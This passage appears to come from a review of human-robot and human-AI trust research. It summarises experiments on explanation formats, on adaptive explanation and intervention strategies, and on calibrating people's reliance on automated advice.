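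In an exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions. This suggests that people don't follow advice they can plainly see is wrong, at least when, unlike some of the drivers, they have no other reason to want it to be right. The color change is less useful as a design, because a system that can mark its own errors could avoid giving those answers.

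The account could also explain the 2022 result. The questions were short and simple, so reading an explanation may have taken about as much effort as answering directly. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret several other null results this way, though they did so after the fact and did not rerun the experiments.

The driving results fit the account only if "effort" means the effort of finding the error, because reading time does not explain them. Trees were the slowest format but did not lead to significantly more inappropriate compliance than language. Feature maps did lead to more, even though people decided faster with them than with trees. A highlighted patch of sky may be quick to look at but easy to miss. Language is not always easy to check either. A sentence about the weather made an error obvious in the car, but a long list of turns made one hard to spot in the maze.

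The maze studies also complicate the idea that people prefer unhelpful explanations. In the last one, people could solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion for full pay, or take less pay and also get an explanation. They gave up more pay for highlighted paths than for written ones, and more in medium mazes than in easy ones. The amounts were tiny (full pay for a medium maze was ten cents), but this kind of preference differs from a questionnaire rating because people had practiced with the explanations and had to decide whether the help was worth the money.

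### Understanding the advice without seeing that it is wrong

In the maze and car studies, the explanation visibly changed when the advice was wrong. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested explanations that gave no such clear sign of an error. Their 274 participants identified birds in 12 photographs using reference pictures. They answered, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12.

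One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw highlighting on the parts of the photograph that had influenced the AI. A third saw the two training photographs the AI treated as most similar, and a fourth saw similar photographs with highlighting. Asking people to answer before they saw the suggestion let the researchers separate those the AI had misled from those who would have made the same mistake alone.

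| Explanation | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 41.1% | 66.9% |
| Highlighting | 83.7% | 33.1% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 79.3% | 49.0% | 65.4% |
| Both | 72.7% | 50.4% | 63.4% |

No style of explanation was significantly better than a suggestion with no explanation. People who saw similar photographs, with or without highlighting, gave up right answers significantly more often than people who saw no explanation. They also accepted good corrections more often than people who saw only highlighting. Similar photographs therefore seem to have made people more likely to follow advice in general, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

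Yet the photographs did help people understand the AI. In a second task, participants guessed the AI's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the suggestion was wrong but the explanation matched it well, people who saw similar photographs identified it correctly about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw only highlighting. But two clear pictures of the suggested bird could also look like evidence that the suggestion was right.

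The analysis was exploratory, and the experiment used only one method of highlighting and one of choosing examples. Still, the result gives reason not to treat people's ability to predict a system as a substitute for relying on it appropriately. The tree that helped people predict the car's actions on the highway might help them overrule it, but only if they could also recognize which of those actions were mistakes.

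### Handwritten reasons and student drivers

Casolin and colleagues took their explanations from a working image classifier. In the driving experiment, the researchers wrote the reasons themselves, and these reasons did not describe how the car chose its route. The car searched the map for the shortest path and was programmed to reverse some of its suggestions. A real system may give a sensible reason for a wrong answer or an odd reason for a right one, and a person trained on the car's rule would misjudge both.

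Writing the reasons by hand may also have given the language explanations an advantage. The experiment used only six sentences, and a few participants said it was easier to memorize the correct ones than to apply the rule. Silva and colleagues later increased the number of sentences to 47 and made the other formats more complex. A pilot with twelve participants showed no significantly different trends, but a pilot that small could easily have missed a change.

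The trees in the other two experiments were accurate because people had designed the machines' rules as small trees. A system that learns its behavior from data may need a much larger tree, which would take longer to read, or a simplified one that leaves out some of what the system does and could lead people to predict the wrong action.

Most of the drivers were university students, none of them was in danger, and the clock stopped while they decided. A passenger in traffic has less time, so a sentence that is quick to read might be more valuable and a decision tree that takes longer might be useless. Someone who supervises the same machine every day might instead learn to read the tree quickly. Asking people what they like does not show which format helps them, so Silva and colleagues next had the car track how each person performed with each format.

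## Robots that adapt their explanations and interventions to the person

A robot can adapt to people by giving them the kind of explanation they like. After their 2022 comparison of seven kinds, Silva and colleagues expected future systems to adopt each user's preferred kind to "maximize trust and utility". Their first driving experiment cast doubt on this idea, since drivers did not perform best with their favorite format. For a second experiment, they designed a car that tracked both drivers' preferences and their mistakes.

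### Choosing a format for each driver

As before, the car suggested a direction at each intersection and gave its reason as a sentence, a feature map or a decision tree. Drivers then chose a direction and said whether they wanted more explanations in that format. For each format, the car counted the yes and no answers and the correct and incorrect turns.

Silva and colleagues used the same calculation to turn each set of counts into probabilities. For each format, the program multiplied the number of bad outcomes by the ratio of all outcomes to good ones, divided the result by the number of formats with at least one bad outcome, and reversed the sign. A softmax function then converted these scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. The calculation relies mainly on bad outcomes because pilot studies had shown them to be rarer and more meaningful than good ones.

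Suppose a driver has taken 2 wrong turns out of 12 with language, 4 out of 9 with feature maps and 2 out of 6 with trees. The first step gives 2 × 12/10 = 2.4 for language, 4 × 9/5 = 7.2 for maps and 2 × 6/4 = 3 for trees. Dividing by three and reversing the sign gives −0.8, −2.4 and −1, which softmax turns into the performance distribution, d_T, of about 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Suppose also that the driver's yes and no answers give a preference distribution, d_P, of 0.6 for language, 0.3 for maps and 0.1 for trees. This driver likes maps more than trees but makes more mistakes with them.

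The car drew each explanation from a weighted average of the two distributions:

d_B = λd_P + (1 − λ)d_T

The weight λ depended on whether the driver seemed likely to make a mistake. A neural network predicted which of three directions the driver would take, using the car's position, the goal, the nearest roadblock and a set of numbers that it adjusted to each driver. If it predicted the best direction, λ was the probability it gave to that direction. If it predicted a wrong one, λ was one minus that probability, so a wrong direction predicted with 80 percent probability gave λ = 0.2.

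| Distribution | Language | Feature map | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, d_P | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Performance, d_T | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Balanced, mistake predicted (λ = 0.2) | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Balanced, right turn predicted (λ = 0.8) | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

When the network predicts a mistake, this driver's chance of seeing a tree explanation rises from 16 to 34 percent, even though trees are the driver's least favorite format.

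The rule can do the opposite of what the researchers intended when the network is unsure. With three directions to choose from, the most likely one may have a probability of only 40 percent. λ is then 0.6 if that direction is wrong and 0.4 if it is right, so the car gives more weight to preferences when it predicts a mistake.

### Balanced selection against four alternatives

The 60 participants had an average age of 25. Each used balanced selection and one of four alternative strategies, so an equal split would put only 15 people in each comparison. They completed a practice task and two calibration tasks, in which the car collected its first counts, and then three tasks with each of their two strategies.

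| Alternative | Inappropriate compliance | What people thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| Random format | Higher than with balanced selection (p = 0.03) | Worse at meeting their preferences (p = 0.04) |
| Preferences only | Higher than with balanced selection (p = 0.02) | More positive feedback during the tasks (p = 0.02) |
| Performance only | No significant difference | No significant difference |
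| Language only | No significant difference | No significant difference |

People using the preference-only car also took more unnecessary steps (p = 0.04). They gave its explanations better feedback while using it, but afterward seemed to rate it lower on how well it met their preferences. Silva and colleagues conclude that people care little about getting their favorite format until they are doing well at the task.

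The results are a reason to take mistakes into account, but they don't show that balancing is worth the extra work. Selecting formats by performance alone did about as well, as far as one can tell from so small an experiment, and it doesn't require predicting the driver's next turn. Using language alone requires no personalization. Silva and colleagues infer from the language result that balanced selection will do no worse than the best single format in a new setting, and would save designers from running a study to find that format. But they tested it in only one setting, and they could easily have missed a real disadvantage in a comparison of about 15 people. They had also trained the network partly on data from the first driving experiment, so in this case they did not avoid the earlier study.

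A more basic limitation is that, to set λ, the car needed the best direction before the driver chose. Finding out afterwards that a turn had been wrong, for example when the driver ran into a roadblock, was too late. But a car that already had the best direction could simply suggest it. Silva and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose taking the right answer from an outside source such as satellite navigation. That would work for routes, but a doctor using a diagnostic program usually has no such source.

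### Estimating whether a person will comply

In the driving study, the car always gave advice and changed only the form of its explanation. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) presents a robot that also decides when to step in. "Mixed-initiative" means the person and the robot can each take control from the other.

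They tested it in a computer game based on Frozen Lake, a standard exercise for programs that learn. The player steers a robot across an eight-by-eight grid of ice with holes and slippery squares. Both can sense whether neighboring squares are slippery, but both make errors, and fog hides parts of the grid from the player. When the player chooses a move, the robot can carry it out, block it or make a different one. The player can then go along with the robot, resist it or accept a penalty to use a sensor that is always right.

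A team starts with 80 points, loses one for each step, ten for each fall and two for each use of the sensor, and gains 30 for reaching the goal. A team that reaches the goal in 20 steps with one fall and two sensor uses scores 80 − 20 − 10 − 4 + 30 = 76.

The robot's planning method, Bayes-POMCP, starts with no data about the player. It uses a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability using two numbers, to represent how likely the player is to comply. Beta(1,1) treats every compliance rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Each acceptance adds one to the first number and each refusal adds one to the second, so three acceptances and one refusal give Beta(4,2), which has a mean of 4/(4 + 2), or 2/3. This estimate is closer to one half than the observed rate of 3/4 because four responses are not much evidence. The full method keeps many such distributions and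 ties them to the history of the game, so the estimate can change during play.

Before each action, the robot simulates 100 ways the game could continue, using the estimate to guess whether the player would comply, and picks the action with the best average result. Suppose blocking a move would save six steps if the player complied, but would otherwise lead to a two-point sensor check. With a compliance rate of 2/3, blocking gains 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 2, or about 3.3 points on average. With a rate of 1/5, it loses 0.4 points, so the robot should let the player carry on.

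### Two experiments on the ice

In the first experiment, with 29 people in the analysis, the robot followed a fixed rule instead of adapting to the player. It stepped in when it calculated that a move would lead to danger or a longer route, and gave way if the player insisted. Each person played two rounds with each of five styles: no help, blocking moves without an explanation, blocking moves with one, taking control without an explanation, and taking control with one.

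All four kinds of intervention improved scores compared with no help. Scores were highest when the robot took control, but most people ranked taking control without an explanation last. Most preferred the robot that blocked moves and explained why, although explanations did not significantly improve scores whether the robot blocked moves or took control. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the game was too simple for explanations to help. They also warn that people might eventually abandon a robot that keeps taking over, even if it performs well.

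They then tested Bayes-POMCP on simulated players who differed in skill and compliance. On the eight-by-eight grid, it scored about 80 on average, compared with 18 for a version that did not model the player. Giving that version five times as many simulations raised its score only to 35.

The second experiment, which analyzed data from 25 new people, compared the adaptive robot with the fixed rule and with a robot that used the same adaptive method to make the team fail. The researchers limited players to five sensor checks so they would have to rely on the robot. The adaptive robot produced the highest scores (p < 0.001), and 17 of the 22 people who ranked the robots put it first. Players also rated it higher for trust and for their willingness to comply.

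This is good evidence that the adaptive robot was better than the fixed rule in this game. It is weaker evidence that estimating compliance was the reason, because the fixed rule also looked less far ahead and could not switch between blocking and taking control. Testing the version without a model of the player on real people would have separated these explanations, but the researchers tried it only on simulated players. Each person also played just two rounds with each robot, which left little time for trust to settle or annoyance to build up.

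### Is higher trust better calibrated?

The adaptive robot helped people more than either of the others did, so it deserved more trust, and people trusted it more. To that extent, their trust matched the robot's quality. But they could also have trusted it more simply because they were pleased when they won. Some people may have trusted the adaptive robot too much and others too little, even as average trust rose.

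The robot misjudged some squares on every map, so some of its interventions were probably wrong. People relied on it appropriately if they accepted the helpful interventions and resisted the harmful ones, but if they accepted both, the extra trust made them easier to mislead. Telling these cases apart would require counting how often people accepted a wrong intervention. The experiment didn't do this and instead measured scores and questionnaire answers. Even "willingness to comply" was a questionnaire rating, with items such as whether the robot's intervention made people willing to improve their decision.

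The robot's estimate has the same gap. It rises whenever a player complies, whether the player has checked the ice or is obeying without thinking. A robot that uses this estimate can learn that Ann usually follows its suggestions, but not that she also follows the wrong ones. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) finds a similar gap in research on decision support, which mostly explains how people come to trust a system, not how to judge whether a particular recommendation deserves that trust.

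The group had planned to measure this directly. In their 2023 proposal for a robot that gives advice in the code-breaking game Mastermind, Natarajan and colleagues aimed to make players less likely to accept bad advice or reject good advice. The robot would estimate each player's trust and skill, and explain its advice only when the expected benefit outweighed the effort of reading the explanation, because constant explanations can overload people.

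In preliminary results from 36 people, feature-importance explanations reduced both the rejection of good advice and the acceptance of bad advice among those who played well alone. Among weaker players, they reduced only the rejection of good advice. If this holds in a larger sample, the explanations do not protect the players who most need protection from bad advice. The proposal reports no significance tests, and the researchers had not yet trained the adaptive robot.

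### What the group recommends

Gombolay has said the goal is suitable trust, not maximum trust. In a 2023 Georgia Tech article about a robot arm that plays table tennis with people, he said that designers often build impressive robots that are "not designed to engender the appropriate level of trust". He also called trust a key driver of people's decisions and said that robots would never leave the lab unless designers learned what makes users feel safe. Making users feel safe can conflict with the goal of suitable trust, because people can feel safe around an unreliable robot.

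In their 2022 article, Silva and colleagues argue that explanations alone will not stop people from relying too much on automated advice, and that researchers need methods aimed specifically at compliance. They say that compliance was nearly constant across the kinds of explanation they compared, but their null results are inconclusive and cannot establish this. Their recommendation is still sound, because drivers in their study sometimes followed a suggestion even when they knew the reason given for it was faulty.

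By the second driving experiment, the priority had shifted from matching drivers' preferences to improving their performance. Natarajan and colleagues put more weight on what people like, because the intervention style that scored best on the ice was also the least popular. The difference may be that people tolerate an explanation they dislike more readily than a loss of control. Drivers who saw a format they disliked could still choose their own route, whereas a robot that takes control overrides the player.

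Silva and colleagues also proposed that an adviser should be easy to challenge and should remind people that it can be wrong. Players could challenge the fixed-rule robot on the ice by repeating a move, and it then gave way. This lets a player who is right go ahead, but also one who is wrong. The researchers did not compare it with a robot that refused to give way, so the overall effect of giving way is unknown. Reminders, like the warning in the simulated life-or-death decisions, don't show people which suggestions are wrong.

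Another approach is to leave people fewer errors to catch. The abstract for Gombolay's Oregon State University talk, *Value Alignment and Safety via Interactive and Explainable Human-Robot Learning*, describes using explainable AI to align and verify what a robot has learned. An engineer with time to study a decision tree could find a bad rule before a driver has to notice its effects within a few seconds.

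### A program that argues against the explanation

Other researchers have proposed giving users a reason to doubt the advice. Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, object to the growing use of language models to turn technical explanations, such as feature-importance scores, into fluent prose. They cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which 306 people judged loan applications. A conversational assistant based on a language model increased people's trust, but they also trusted the system when its predictions were wrong.

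Suh and colleagues would have the language model act as a devil's advocate. It would point out uncertainty, offer rival explanations and show what small changes would reverse the answer. In the 2022 question about Carl's drink, an ordinary explanation of the answer "coffee" might mention the break room at work. A devil's advocate could add that Carl wants no more stimulation, which counts against coffee and would give the user a specific error to check.

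The proposal is untested, and Suh and colleagues say their suggested prompts need experiments. A program that objects to everything could talk people out of good advice as well as bad, so an experiment would have to measure both how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice. One of the prompts instead challenges users who disagree with the AI, asking whether they have missed something that influenced the system. This might help a user who is wrong, but it puts pressure on one who has correctly spotted an error.

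People may also dislike the extra work. Suh and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues on designs that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. These designs helped people make correct decisions when the AI was wrong, but the ones that reduced over-reliance most received the lowest ratings. A system that chose formats by preference alone would tend to drop those designs.

### Aiming for enough trust

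In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) ask how much trust a task requires. They focus on dangerous work such as search and rescue, where people may have to work with an unfamiliar robot. Their goal is "trust satisficing", or keeping trust at a level good enough for the team to do its job. The required level changes during a mission. A rescuer might let a robot search an empty building alone but want much more assurance before letting it choose between finishing the search and helping a civilian escape.

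Before a mission, the team would learn how the robot makes decisions and where it may fail. During the mission, the system would estimate people's trust in the robot from signs such as eye movements or how closely people and robots coordinate their movements. It could then build trust, reduce it if the robot is poorly suited to the task, or give people more control so that the task requires less trust.

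This framework includes the option of reducing trust, whereas the researchers credited the group's adaptive robots for earning more of it. But a person can trust a robot enough for a task and still trust it more than it deserves. Suppose a search requires a trust rating of five out of seven, the operator's rating is four, and the robot is too unreliable to deserve even that. Raising the rating to five would let the search begin but would make the over-trust worse. Giving the operator direct control might lower the requirement to three, so the search could go ahead without adding to the over-trust, although a rating of four would still be more than the robot deserves.

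Webb and Hunt present a framework, not a tested system. Measuring trust during a rescue would be hard, and eye tracking requires equipment that an improvised team may not have. Even with a perfect measurement of trust, the system would also need information about how reliable the robot is in the conditions it faces to choose between building trust and reducing it.
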